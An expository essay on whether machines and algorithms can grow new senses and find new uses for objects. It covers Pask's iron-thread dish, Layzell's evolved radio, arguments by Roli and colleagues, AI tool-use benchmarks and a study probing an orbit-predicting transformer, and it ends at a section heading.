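Pierce and Kuipers describe their learning methods as knowledge the agent has from the start. Those methods assume that the motors' effects are roughly linear, that the robot stops as soon as its motors do, and that nothing else moves. The simulation also had no sensor noise. In *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues later called the problem solved in this earlier work "very restricted" and turned to physical robots.

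The learning rule caused a failure in a circular room. The agent still learned to turn and advance, but it found nothing to steer by. The robot can advance a long way beside a straight wall without changing its distance from the wall, but it can't do this beside a curved one, so the agent's test classed the effect of advancing as unpredictable. The distance readings contained enough information to follow the curve. An engineer could have written a rule for doing so, and a better learner with the same 29 numbers would have succeeded.

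The same rule led the agent to discard the battery voltage as something to steer by. The voltage fell so slowly that the agent classed it as constant, along with the broken sensor. Hutter's robot with the dying battery would have needed that reading.

The room an agent learns in can also distort its model of its own sensors and motors. In a room 6 metres long and half a metre wide, opposite sensors tended to give similar readings, because both faced a nearby wall or both faced down the room. The agent concluded that its sensors formed a four-dimensional arrangement and that it had three basic movements. When the agent learned in a cluttered room of ordinary width instead, its model still worked in a T-shaped room.

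The builders also chose the sampling rate. The agent detects motion by comparing each set of readings with the next, taken a tenth of a second later. If the robot moves so fast that successive readings are unrelated, the motion patterns become meaningless, and the agent cannot increase the rate.

The choice of sensors set the firmest limit. The distance sensors reach one metre, and in an empty room of 6 by 4 metres, a third of the floor is more than a metre from every wall. All 23 working sensors read 1.0 anywhere in that area. The agent can use its memory of how it got there, but the readings don't show where in that area it is. Pierce and Kuipers' agent could identify the broken sensor as useless, but it could not repair it or grow another, as some physical devices have done.

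## Devices that grew their own sensors

In two experiments, a physical device acquired a sense that nobody had designed. In the 1950s, a dish of iron salts came to distinguish two musical tones. Around 2000, some versions of a device that was supposed to become an oscillator became radio receivers instead.

### Iron threads in a dish

Gordon Pask was a British pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. In 1958 he demonstrated several devices made of small platinum electrodes in a dish of acidic ferrous sulphate solution. *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* (Bird and Di Paolo, 2008) explains how they worked. Iron comes out of the solution and forms a thread where the current between electrodes is strongest. The thread conducts better than the liquid, so it draws more current and tends to keep growing. A thread that carries no current dissolves.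 The power supply delivers only a limited current, so threads compete for it. Each thread grows many fine branches, most of which dissolve, leaving the one on the path of greatest current.

How the network of threads grows also depends on its history. Redistributing the current slowly replaces the old network with a new one, but the old one tends to grow back when the original currents return. The longer the old network had been stable, the more slowly it breaks down and the faster it recovers.

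To train a dish, a person connected some of the electrodes to an output device and increased the current supply whenever the output was right. The extra current allowed more threads to grow but did not determine where. Threads respond to vibration, temperature, acidity and magnetic fields as well as to current. If an arrangement of threads made the output change with a sound, and the person rewarded that change with more current, the arrangement could outcompete others. In about half a day, Pask trained a dish to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. He grew another that detected magnetism and a third that detected acidity.

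The idea for the ear came one night in 1956 or 1957, when Pask was working with Stafford Beer, another cybernetician. They had cut sections out of some threads and watched the gap travel from one electrode to the other until it closed. As a harder test, they asked whether the threads could adapt to sound, which had never affected their growth before. They lowered a microphone from a window towards the dawn traffic on Baker Street in London, and Beer recalled Pask solemnly announcing, "It's growing an ear."

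The evidence for this is thin. Beer could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the dish, and Bird and Di Paolo know of no independent replication. It is also unclear from their account how the microphone's signal reached the dish. If it drove a loudspeaker, the threads had to register the vibration themselves, but if it went straight to the electrodes, the microphone did the sensing and the threads only sorted its signals. The later tones raise a similar doubt, because British mains electricity alternates at 50 Hz and often produces a hum at 100 Hz too. A replication would have to check that the dish was responding to sound and not to electrical interference.

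### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

In the 1990s, engineers began to search for circuits with evolutionary algorithms, which test a set of random designs and then copy, mix and mutate the best to produce the next generation. Using a small corner of a reconfigurable chip, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. An engineer would have used a timer, but the evolved circuit had none. According to Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), it relied on a subtle electrical property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance, which changed the circuit's internal delays depending on the input frequency. The circuit used physics that designers normally try to suppress, but it did not acquire a new sense, because the signals arrived on an input that Thompson had provided.

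Paul Layzell built a board with about 1,500 electronic switches, which a computer could set in under a millisecond to connect components in almost any pattern. He plugged in ten transistors and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a circuit whose output would rise and fall steadily 25,000 times a second. Such circuits, called oscillators, usually get their timing from a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so he wanted an oscillator without one.

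A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so at first the algorithm had nothing to build on. Layzell therefore rewarded any output at all, even noise:

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output and f is its average frequency over 20 measurements. The terms f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of those measurements, so a steady signal scores more than an erratic one. The constant k converts frequency into volts and makes a perfect match with the target worth 3. At 60 Hz or below, a circuit scored only a, which kept it from earning credit for the 50 Hz hum of the mains.

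These invented readings show how the score works:

| Circuit | Strength | Frequency | f_min / f_max | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no output | 0 V | None | – | 0 |
| Gives faint noise | 0.005 V | Too weak to measure | – | 0.005 |
| Amplifies a radio signal | 0.03 V | 22 kHz | 0.9 | 2.41 |
| Oscillates on target | 0.1 V | 25 kHz | 1 | 3.1 |

The frequency meter registered only signals stronger than 0.01 volts. A circuit that amplified noise therefore scored slightly higher at first, and much higher once the meter could register the noise. The formula does not depend on where the signal comes from. Layzell had guarded against interference from the mains but had not thought of other sources.

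Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. But an oscilloscope showed that some high-scoring circuits had a weak output with an unstable frequency. These circuits had apparently amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory. Each circuit had 5 milliseconds to settle, and the measurements then took only 2 milliseconds, during which the radio signals were steady enough to score well.

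These circuits used the metal tracks printed on the board as a radio aerial. The tracks led to an open switch with such a high resistance that hardly any of the faint signal leaked away. Many of the circuits that did not oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near. Bird, Layzell and colleagues described the circuits again a year later in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*. An editing error in that article credited the aerial to the researchers instead of the circuits, and the journal had to print a correction.

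The radio is much better documented than the ear. In both cases only the interface changed, since neither device had a world model. The radio circuit's output depended on nearby computers, but the circuit contained no representation of a computer or a radio wave.

### Letters, words and wet cloths

Cariani classifies devices by which of their parts can change with experience. Fixed devices, such as thermostats and most factory robots, have no such parts. A device with adaptive coordination keeps the same sensors and actuators but can change how it turns readings into actions. Cariani's *The functional organization of self-constructing observer-actors* (2014) puts virtually all trainable machines in this group, which would include Pierce and Kuipers' agent. A device with adaptive sensing and acting can also alter its sensors and actuators or build new ones, as Pask's dish did.

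Bird and colleagues compare a device's basic readings and actions to letters of an alphabet. Learning makes new words from the existing letters, whereas a new sensor adds a letter. Their example of a fixed alphabet is the Khepera, a small research robot with 16 light and infrared sensors that can each give 1,024 readings. That allows about 10⁴⁸ combinations, but the robot can't detect sound with any of them.

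Epistemic autonomy is Cariani's term for a device's ability to choose or build its own sensors, and so its own perceptual categories. The degree of autonomy depends on how much of its sensors' structure the device controls. The designer of such a device no longer has to foresee every feature a task will require.

Cariani describes four ways to widen a device's senses. The simplest is a prosthesis, an object placed between the world and an existing sensor. A Geiger counter, for example, turns radiation into clicks that a person can hear. If the household robot had an arm, it could wrap its thermometer in a wet cloth. In a bathroom at 18 °C, evaporation would cool the thermometer to about 11 °C in dry air but only about 17 °C in very damp air. The robot could then distinguish two rooms that had given it identical readings, though it could not read the air temperature directly until it removed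 the cloth.

Another way is active measurement, which means acting in order to observe the result. The robot does this when it heats the bathroom to find out whether the window is open. This needs no new hardware, but the robot can't use its actuators for anything else while it is measuring.

A device can also build new sensors. Cariani's biological example is the immune system, which keeps producing slightly different antibodies and makes more of those that bind well to an invader. Evolution also builds new sensors, over much longer periods and often from parts that had another function. Bird and Layzell trace the small bones of the mammalian ear back to a bone that supported the gills of fish and later their jaws.

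The last way is internal sensing, in which the outside world disturbs something inside a device and the device grows detectors for the parts of the disturbance that matter. For example, vibrations entered Pask's liquid, and the threads grew in response. Cariani suggests that brains do something similar when groups of neurons form to detect new patterns in signals from the eyes and ears. In that case, the brain's ontology changes while its interface stays the same.

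### Could a simulation grow a new sensor?

Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to evolve a truly new sensor in a simulation. The programmer must specify how each stimulus affects each simulated sensor, and must leave out most of the world to keep the program fast enough. Evolution can then select only from the interactions the programmer has specified. A simulated agent might start to use a stimulus it had ignored, but Bird and Layzell would not count this as a new sensor, because the programmer had already included that stimulus in the simulation.

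Their own experiments provide some support. Layzell simulated the evolved oscillators with all the stray capacitance he expected in the real circuits, and the simulated versions did not oscillate. In earlier experiments, some circuits stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, because it had been their path to ground. A simulation reproduced that behaviour once it included the oscilloscope as a resistance, but someone first had to discover that the oscilloscope mattered.

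However, a programmer can write down general laws instead of a list of interactions. A program that solved the equations of electromagnetism for the whole laboratory would simulate radio reception even if its author had never heard of radio. The real board also obeys fixed laws, so if fixed laws ruled out a new sensor, the evolved radio would not count as one either. Bird and colleagues accept that it is undecided whether pure computation can create new basic elements of this kind.

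A rough calculation shows that the practical difficulty is still severe. A laboratory of 5 by 5 by 3 metres contains 75 million one-centimetre cells, which are too coarse to show the tracks on the board. Even at that resolution, a standard simulation of electromagnetic waves advances by about 20 trillionths of a second per step, so the 7 milliseconds of one test would take about 350 million steps. A processor that updated ten billion cells a second would take a month for each circuit. The simulation would also need the measured properties of every transistor, because replacing transistors with nominally identical ones changed an evolved oscillator's frequency by as much as 30%.

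A programmer could make the simulation far cheaper by leaving out effects that don't matter, but would have to know in advance which those are. Bird and Layzell are therefore right about the practical obstacle, but their argument does not show that simulated evolution is limited in principle. (An argument that no algorithm can find truly new uses for things also turns on whether somebody must list the possibilities beforehand.)

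### What people and materials supplied

The physical devices could also draw on only a limited set of possibilities. Iron responds to magnets and dissolves in acid, so Pask's threads had some sensitivity to magnetism and acidity before he trained them. The tracks on Layzell's board could pick up radio signals before the first circuit evolved. Training and evolution connected these sensitivities to an output and strengthened them. The designer's choice of material limits what a device can come to sense, even if the designer does not know what those limits are.

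People also decided what counted as success. Pask judged the output and supplied the current, while Layzell wrote the formula and provided the frequency meter. Neither device could detect that it lacked a sense it needed. Cariani proposed connecting a Pask-like device to an ordinary trainable classifier, so that the device would search for new features whenever the classifier could not reach the desired performance. This could work if the classifier's answers are scored. Without a score, the classifier would first need something like the predictive check on the biased coin.

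The circuits also depended heavily on where they evolved. Some of the oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby workbench was disconnected from the mains. They worked again, whether the iron was on or off, if the computer reset the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell compare such circuits to organisms specialised for a stable habitat. Layzell could have tested every candidate in several rooms to favour sturdier designs, but this would probably have eliminated the radios, which depended on the computers in one laboratory. It is also hard to predict when such a circuit will fail. The researchers could not fully explain how the oscillators worked, partly because they could not probe the electronics inside the switches.

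### The metasensor

In *Metasensor*, Braccini (2024) found that researchers had done little in this direction since Pask and Thompson, mainly because ordinary hardware cannot change its own physical structure. Most work on sensor evolution instead uses algorithms to choose the number, type and position of ready-made sensors. In one such study, the algorithm produced the best robots when it could change both the sensors and the control program, and these robots used fewer sensors than allowed even though extra ones carried no penalty. One exception is a robot that extrudes hot-melt glue to reshape the tool at the end of its arm, but Braccini considers this method expensive and too closely tied to one material and one purpose.

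His own proposal, the metasensor, is an extra layer between the world and a finished robot. Adaptive software converts readings from additional sensors into signals the robot's existing sensors can detect. In the simplest version, a thermometer controls a lamp that shines on a robot with only a light sensor, so the robot can respond to heat without any change to its own program. In Cariani's terms, the metasensor is a prosthesis that can learn what to pass on.

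The journal version, Braccini's *Metasensor* (2025), added a test in simulation. The robot's program steered it away from light, and the new task was to keep off three red areas that covered about a third of the floor. The metasensor had four ground sensors that detected red and could shine light on the robot's left and right light sensors. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted a small neural network that controlled the lights. In 30 separate runs, the median solution spent 53.5 of 1,000 steps on red, whereas a robot that wandered evenly over the floor would have spent about 333. A version that Braccini programmed by hand, using his knowledge of how the robot reacted to light, averaged 77.9 steps on red.

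Braccini presents this as the first true sensor evolution in a robotic system. In the test, though, he chose the four ground sensors and decided that they would detect red. Evolution found only a useful way to convert their readings into light, which is adaptive coordination in Cariani's taxonomy. For a more open search, he suggests broadband sensors, such as one that detects electric fields from 10 MHz to 26.5 GHz. These would give the metasensor many signals that nobody had selected for the task, although it still could not detect anything outside the sensors' range.

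## The engine block and the coconut: can an algorithm find a new use for a thing?

Engineers design an engine block to drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, or a wine rack with bottles in its cylinder bores. Its corners can crack a coconut. The psychologist James Gibson called such possibilities affordances. An affordance is something an object or situation lets a particular agent do, so cracking a coconut on the block is not an affordance for an agent too weak to swing the coconut.

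Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, use the engine block to argue that no computer program can have general intelligence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
2. Nobody can deduce one use of an object from another.
3. An algorithm works deductively within an ontology that someone gave it.
4. So an algorithm cannot discover an affordance that its ontology does not already contain.
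5. General intelligence requires the ability to discover new affordances.
6. So no algorithm can have general intelligence.

"Algorithm" here means any computation that a universal Turing machine could run, including neural networks, robot controllers and planning programs.

They call the uses of an object indefinite, which is different from infinite. A screwdriver can open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. There may be only finitely many such uses, but new objects and goals make new uses possible. For example, nobody in 1900 could have listed opening a phone's SIM tray among the uses of a paper clip.

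The uses also have no logical connection with one another. An engine block works as a paperweight because it is heavy, but its weight does not imply that it has the hard, sharp corners needed to crack open a coconut. A program that kept improving engine blocks as paperweights would never arrive at this second use.

A planning program could discover that an engine block can crack coconuts if its file included the facts that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that breakable things break when they hit such corners, and that coconuts are breakable. Roli and colleagues would then say that the programmer had already put the discovery in. They make the same point about other kinds of inference. Someone who concludes from many black ravens that all ravens are black must already have the categories "raven" and "black", and a mechanic who blames a flat battery picks it from a known list of parts.

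### The robot and the coconut

Roli and colleagues consider a robot that has to open coconuts. Its only tool is an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight, and throwing the coconuts at a wall does not work. Moving about at random, the robot bumps into the block and registers that it is hard and sharp. It also finds that it can push the block to the left. Roli and colleagues ask how the robot could know that the block's hardness and sharpness will help and that being able to push it left will not. If opening a coconut takes several steps, no single step cracks it, so the robot can't tell whether it is getting closer. They conclude that the robot would depend on luck unless its programmer had supplied the answer.

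They trace this difficulty to two older problems. The symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad named in 1990, is the question of how the symbols in a program come to refer to anything outside it. Harnad compared them to a Chinese–Chinese dictionary used by someone who knows no Chinese, where every word leads only to more words. For the robot, the problem is deciding which patterns in its sensor and motor signals should get a symbol such as "hard and sharp". Pierce and Kuipers' agent solved a small part of this when it worked out "turn" and "advance" from unlabelled numbers, although its builders had decided what kind of pattern it should look for.

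The frame problem began as a difficulty in logic that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program that reasons about actions needs information about what each action leaves unchanged. For instance, pushing the engine block does not repaint the walls or open a window. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might need to write nearly 100,000 such statements. Planning languages usually avoid the need for them by treating anything an action's description does not mention as unchanged.

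Philosophers later used the name for the wider problem of how an agent can tell which facts matter to its task without examining all the ones that don't. The coconut robot faces this wider problem.

### Goals and living things

What matters to an agent depends on its goals, and Roli and colleagues hold that an algorithm has none of its own. They explain an organism's goals by organisational closure, in which each working part of a system helps produce other parts and depends on them for its own production. In a living cell, for example, enzymes speed up the reactions that make more enzymes. The cell dies if this process stops, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad. They therefore count a bacterium as an agent, but not a chess program.

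Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, adds that a program does not build the computer it runs on, whereas a cell builds its own machinery. One can store a program, erase it and load it again without changing how it performs. He uses the term "digital ontology" for everything available to a program, including its code, its data and any correlations hidden in the data, and argues that the program can never go beyond it. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*, also deny that language models are autonomous agents, partly because a model is not the product of its own activity.

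Programs and bacteria differ in this way, but it is unclear why the difference should stop a program from finding new uses for things. If the robot's owner wants a coconut opened, that goal already makes hard corners relevant and the colour of the walls irrelevant. Roli and colleagues also say that an algorithm's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so nothing it does comes from its own internal history. This is wrong for any program with a memory, such as the robot that counted identical doors.

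In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) make a more general argument, which starts by distinguishing small worlds, in which every problem is well defined, from large worlds, in which an agent must first work out what the problem is. They call picking out what matters in a large world "relevance realization". If an agent does this by searching for the relevant features, it must first limit the search, so it needs to know which limits are relevant. If it searches for those too, that search needs limits of its own, and so on without end. They conclude that relevance realization cannot be entirely algorithmic, although programs can imitate parts of it.

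The regress is real, but an agent can escape it by starting with some things it already treats as relevant. A bacterium, for example, never had to discover that sugar and certain toxins matter, because evolution gave it chemistry that responds to them. Training or a programmer can give a program a similar start, which the program can then revise.

In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) turned the theory into a software design. Their harness has a language model summarise what each document in a large collection contributes to a question, then reread every document in light of the summaries of all the others. One example asks whom Dracula killed in Bram Stoker's novel. A newspaper cutting in the novel mentions an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's helm. This seems to have little to do with the question until the model has read the ship's log, in which the captain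 plans to tie his hands to the wheel. The harness beat the strongest of nine alternatives by 19.9 percentage points on one benchmark and 8.4 on another.

So an algorithm can revise what it treats as relevant as it learns more. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that a person supplied the question, and that any program will always miss some part of a large world. The second reply is hard to test because it does not specify a task that programs will fail.

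### Listing the uses and deducing them

An agent doesn't need a complete list of an object's uses to find a new one, just as people keep thinking of new jokes even though nobody can list every joke.

Listing the robot's possible movements is also easier than listing descriptions of uses. Suppose its arm has seven joints, each with 100 settings, and the robot acts for 100 time steps. That makes 10¹⁴⁰⁰ sequences of commands, which include every way this arm could use the engine block in that time, at this level of precision, whether or not anybody has thought of it. The robot could never try more than a tiny fraction of them. Roli and colleagues are right that random search would be hopeless, but the time it would take does not show that a better search is impossible.

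They are also right that being a paperweight doesn't imply being a coconut cracker, but both uses follow from the block's shape, mass and hardness, together with the laws of mechanics. A simulator built on those laws would cover cracking a coconut with the block, just as one built on the laws of electromagnetism would cover radio reception. A robot with such a simulator can test an idea before it moves, and can improve on near misses in the simulation.

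Roli and colleagues could say that the use was already implicit in the simulator's laws. They make a similar argument about chess programs, saying that the surprising moves all follow from the rules and the surprise reflects only the observer's limits. They are right that surprise alone does not prove novelty. But if everything that follows from general laws counts as old, then the coconut trick was already implicit in Newton's mechanics, and a person who knows mechanics discovers nothing by cracking a coconut this way.

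### What "deductive" describes

The claim that algorithms work deductively could be about how a program runs or about the conclusions it reaches. Suppose a program inspects ten coconuts, finds them all brown and prints "all coconuts are brown". The program's execution is deductive, since anyone who knows the code and the data can deduce what it will print. But the printed statement is a guess that does not follow from ten observations, and it is false because young coconuts are green.

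The argument needs the claim to hold for a program's conclusions, but it doesn't, because programs often reach conclusions by guessing. That leaves the point about ravens, that someone must supply the categories in which the program guesses. Roli and colleagues apply this point to neural networks too. They accept that nobody writes down a network's ontology, but argue that it is implicit in the variables that describe the data and in the objective that the designers chose.

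How much this limits the network depends on the variables. A camera with 100 by 100 pixels and 256 shades of grey can produce about 10²⁴⁰⁸² different pictures. Any property visible in the pictures, such as a sharp corner, corresponds to some way of sorting them into groups, and a large enough network can learn to sort them that way without anyone having named the property. The designers fixed the interface, here the pixels, but left the categories open, and Roli and colleagues don't distinguish between the two.

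They could also call the set of all programs a predefined ontology, and in a sense it is one. AIXI considers every program, but it still cannot represent a world that no program can simulate or learn a fact that makes no difference to its percepts. Neither limit rules out the coconut trick, which is ordinary mechanics that a camera can record. Calling a space of possibilities predefined therefore does not show that it lacks anything useful. A real learner may well miss the trick, but for the practical reason that it will explore very little of that space.

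### Would the argument apply to brains?

People also receive information through sense organs they did not choose, and their brain cells follow physical laws. One could say that all the possible states of a brain form a predefined space too. If that ruled out finding new affordances, people could not find any either.

Roli and colleagues answer that organisms are not Turing machines and that some of their behaviour is not computable. They cite the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued mathematically that an organism has no largest model, meaning that any formal model of it can be extended but will still leave out some of its behaviour. But this does not identify anything a crow does with a stick that a program could not. They also say that organisms discover new features of the world through semiosis, or the making of meaning, but this names the ability without explaining how it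 works or why a program could not have it.

Jaeger accepts that computers can approximate physical processes but insists that a simulation is not the thing it simulates. A simulated storm, for example, makes nobody wet. However, a robot running a good enough approximation of a crow's brain could use a tool to pull real food out of a tube, and that would count as tool use even though the brain was simulated.

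Roli and colleagues also consider the objection that nobody could tell a sophisticated imitation of agency from the real thing. They reply that their account of organisms explains more than an algorithmic one. Even if it does, the argument would then be about what agency is, and an engineer could no longer use it to predict which jobs a robot will be unable to do.

### The evolved radio as a counterexample

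In Layzell's evolved radio, a search algorithm made an aerial out of the tracks on a circuit board. This looks like a direct counterexample, because nobody had listed this use of the tracks and it does not follow from their normal job of connecting components. The radio also counts against the claim that having a body gives an algorithm nothing, because the aerial came from the physical board.

Roli and colleagues could point out that the program never represented an aerial. They could add that Layzell chose the goal and gave credit for partial success, while the coconut robot gets no such credit. Jaeger also notes that software can rearrange a reconfigurable chip only within predefined limits, not according to needs of its own.

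The point about representation is the strongest of these. The algorithm exploited an affordance without having any concept of it. But Roli and colleagues claim that algorithms can neither identify nor exploit new affordances, and the radio is evidence that an algorithm can exploit one.

### Mathematics

Roli and colleagues use mathematics as an example of creativity that goes beyond algorithms. They quote Andrew Wiles, who described proving Fermat's Last Theorem as moving through dark rooms, stumbling over the furniture until he found the light switch. They call each move into a new room an insight, and say that insight "is not algorithmic".

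In 2026, AI systems settled several famous problems. The first was Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Three points can form three such pairs, and four can form five. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported.

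By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. Under the conjecture, if a map built from polynomials scales volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse it. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers.

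The AI that found the Jacobian counterexample could be said to have only searched the space of all polynomials, but Wiles could equally be said to have only searched the space of all finite strings of symbols, which contains his proof. Whether or not searching a predefined space rules out insight, the same conclusion applies to both, so mathematics no longer supports the claim that algorithms lack something people have. Jaeger had already listed intricate proofs with many steps among the well-defined tasks at which algorithms outperform people. The 2026 results fit that view, but accepting it means giving up the example on which the 2022 paper relied.

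The results are weaker evidence about whether AI can form new concepts. People posed all three problems, and each had an exact meaning before any AI worked on it. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a list of polynomials, which is not a new kind of object, though the model may have needed new concepts to find it. A proof may introduce new definitions, but knowing that AI helped with the proof doesn't tell us whether the AI or a person thought of them.

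Mathematics is also an odd place to look for a changed ontology, because mathematicians can define nearly all their concepts in terms of sets. A new concept such as a group is closer to the household robot's "cold room" than to its air currents. Set theory could already express it, but the concept can make a proof easier to find. Better evidence would be a concept that an AI introduced for one problem and mathematicians then found useful for others.

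### Tests of improvised tool use

Language models have improved quickly at choosing substitute tools. In a 2023 test by Eunice Yiu and colleagues, one task was to choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove for drawing a circle without a compass. Overall, adults chose correctly 95.7% of the time, children 85.2% and GPT-4 75.9%.

Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote 20 new tasks of this kind so that models could not have memorised the answers. In one, the best substitute for a hammer was a saucepan, and the wrong answers included a screwdriver and a saw. People scored 88.2%, and GPT-4o scored 86.0% when prompted to assess each object separately. With nine objects to choose from, people scored 79.1%, and GPT-4o scored 71.0% without that prompt.

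One task was to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, and the right answer was a ruler. In a first experiment, 80% of people chose it, but GPT-4o usually chose a peeler, on the grounds that a ruler is not sharp enough. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that knowing a ruler will cut through a cucumber may take experience of handling both.

These tests are multiple choice, so the right object is already among the options. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) made the choice harder. The researchers had GPT-5.2 describe the parts of about 4,000 household objects and generate some 157,000 uses for them, then worked backwards from individual uses to about 14,000 problems. A model had to choose both the right object and the right part of it. On average, ten models chose the right object 51% of the time, but the right object and part only 19% of the time. The models did worse on rare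 uses than on common ones.

GPT-5.2 itself scored 18%, although it had generated the uses. It could get from an object to a use far more easily than from a problem to the object that solves it, and the coconut robot needs the second ability. (The scores may be somewhat harsh, because only one object and part counted as correct, and language models had judged that no alternative was better.)

Robots can add physical tests to a language model's suggestions. In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) came close to building the coconut test. Their robot arm could already pull a puck towards itself with a toy hockey stick. It then had to do this without the stick, choosing from objects such as a walking cane, a selfie stick and a crowbar. A language model suggested features that might matter, such as the length of the shaft and the angle of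 the blade. The system changed these features one at a time in a simulation to find which affected success, then looked for real objects with suitable values. The other tasks were to scoop sweets out of a bowl and, for a four-legged robot, to find something to step on to reach a high shelf.

| Task | Suitable tools found with simulated tests | Suitable tools found by GPT-5.2 alone |
|---|---|---|
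| Pulling | 90% | 20% |
| Scooping | 40% | 0% |
| Reaching | 66.7% | 0% |

If the language model never suggests a feature that matters, no later step can recover it. Akbulut and colleagues put the share of missed features at about 4%. This is a practical version of the limit Roli and colleagues describe. However, no programmer wrote the list of features, and the system can request more when a tool fails.

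Models can also invent tools. In *VLMgineer* (2025), a vision-language model designed new tools for a robot and the movements for using them. An evolutionary search then improved both in simulation. The resulting designs beat existing human-made tools on everyday tasks.

In *A²-VLA* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on GPT-6 Astra revised its ideas about what makes a tool work. The agent watched demonstrations with a few tools, guessed which part of each made it work, and tested the guess in simulation with other tools. When it had to lift a keyring with an unfamiliar tool, the first part it chose missed the ring, and a later attempt let the ring slide off. The agent then settled on a flat or slightly hollow stretch near the tip, which the robot had to hold nearly level. Over six rounds, success on this task rose from 51.3% to 81.3%. Across three tasks with unfamiliar tools,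 the agent averaged 86.1% in simulation, compared with 37.8% when Astra simply chose which part to use.

The agent worked out which properties of an object to look for, which Roli and colleagues said the coconut robot could not do. It had a lot of help, since people set the task and Astra had learned about hooks and edges from human writing. Agents that must form concepts of objects in unfamiliar games get less help of that kind. On real robots, the success rate fell to 35.3%. It was only 47.3% even when people chose the relevant features, so most of the failures came from handling the tool.

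## Predicting orbits without finding gravity

The agent that learned to lift a keyring had to find the right part of each tool, because the ring fell off when it chose the wrong one. Developers train many other models only to predict what comes next, and a model can do that well with the wrong concepts. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between masses, which also explains why things fall to the ground. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that had learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, had also found the force that Newton used to explain them.

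### Two predictors that agree on every orbit

Suppose a planet circles a star like the sun once every 365 days, at the Earth's distance. One predictor works out the circle and the speed from past positions, then uses them to predict future positions. Ancient astronomers handled less regular paths by adding epicycles, smaller circles that ride on the first. With enough of them, a predictor can fit any closed orbit. A second predictor computes the star's pull on the planet at each moment and how that pull changes the planet's motion.

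| Question | Continuing the circle | Computing the pull |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the planet after 91 days? | A quarter of the way round | A quarter of the way round |
| Where is it after ten orbits? | Back at the start | Back at the start |
| What if the star suddenly loses half its mass? | Nothing changes | The planet leaves and never returns |
| What if something stops the planet dead? | It stays where it is | It falls into the star in about 65 days |

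If no star in the training data loses mass and no planet stops, the data cannot favour either predictor. Unlike the learner that settled on the wrong coin bias, the circle predictor makes no errors that a predictive check could catch. Its ontology lacks the masses and forces needed to answer the last two questions.

### The training data

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, leaving out the planets' tiny pulls on one another. They recorded the positions of all the bodies every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own symbol, so that a transformer could learn to predict the next symbol as a language model predicts the next word. The transformer had 109 million parameters, and the data contained 20 billion tokens.

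On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its average squared error was smaller than if it had assumed that the planets don't move, by a factor of about 6,000 one step ahead and about 1,000 a hundred steps ahead.

### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some generalisations over others when several fit the data. Vafa and colleagues measure it by fine-tuning copies of a trained network on many small new tasks.

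The simplest version uses a corridor with five places, much like de Blanc's. A network learns to predict sequences of the moves "left", "right" and "stay", always starting from the left end. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end in the second place. The researchers then randomly label each place 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences, and test it on other sequences. If the network generalises by place, it will give the same answer for any two sequences that end in the same place.

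A transformer always predicted legal moves, but it scored 0.48 for treating the same place consistently and 0.68 for telling different places apart, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

For the orbits, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Each of 100 small tasks had 100 examples, labelled with a random weighted sum of these quantities. A network that generalised from the Newtonian state would make similar predictions for similar states. This network's predictions often differed between very similar states, and were often similar even when the states were very different.

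Vafa and colleagues found a possible explanation in the board game Othello. They took networks that already predicted legal moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the whole board. The networks often got pieces wrong, but the boards they produced frequently allowed the same next moves as the real ones. Training on moves had rewarded the networks only for distinctions that affect which moves are legal.

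However, the probe can underestimate what a network has learned. A transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.62 at telling different boards apart, while one without that training scored 0.84. The two were about equal at treating the same board alike. But when both then had to learn which player had more pieces, the one trained on moves was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. Its earlier training had clearly helped it represent the board in ways the probe's small random tasks did not detect.

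### Five formulas for one force

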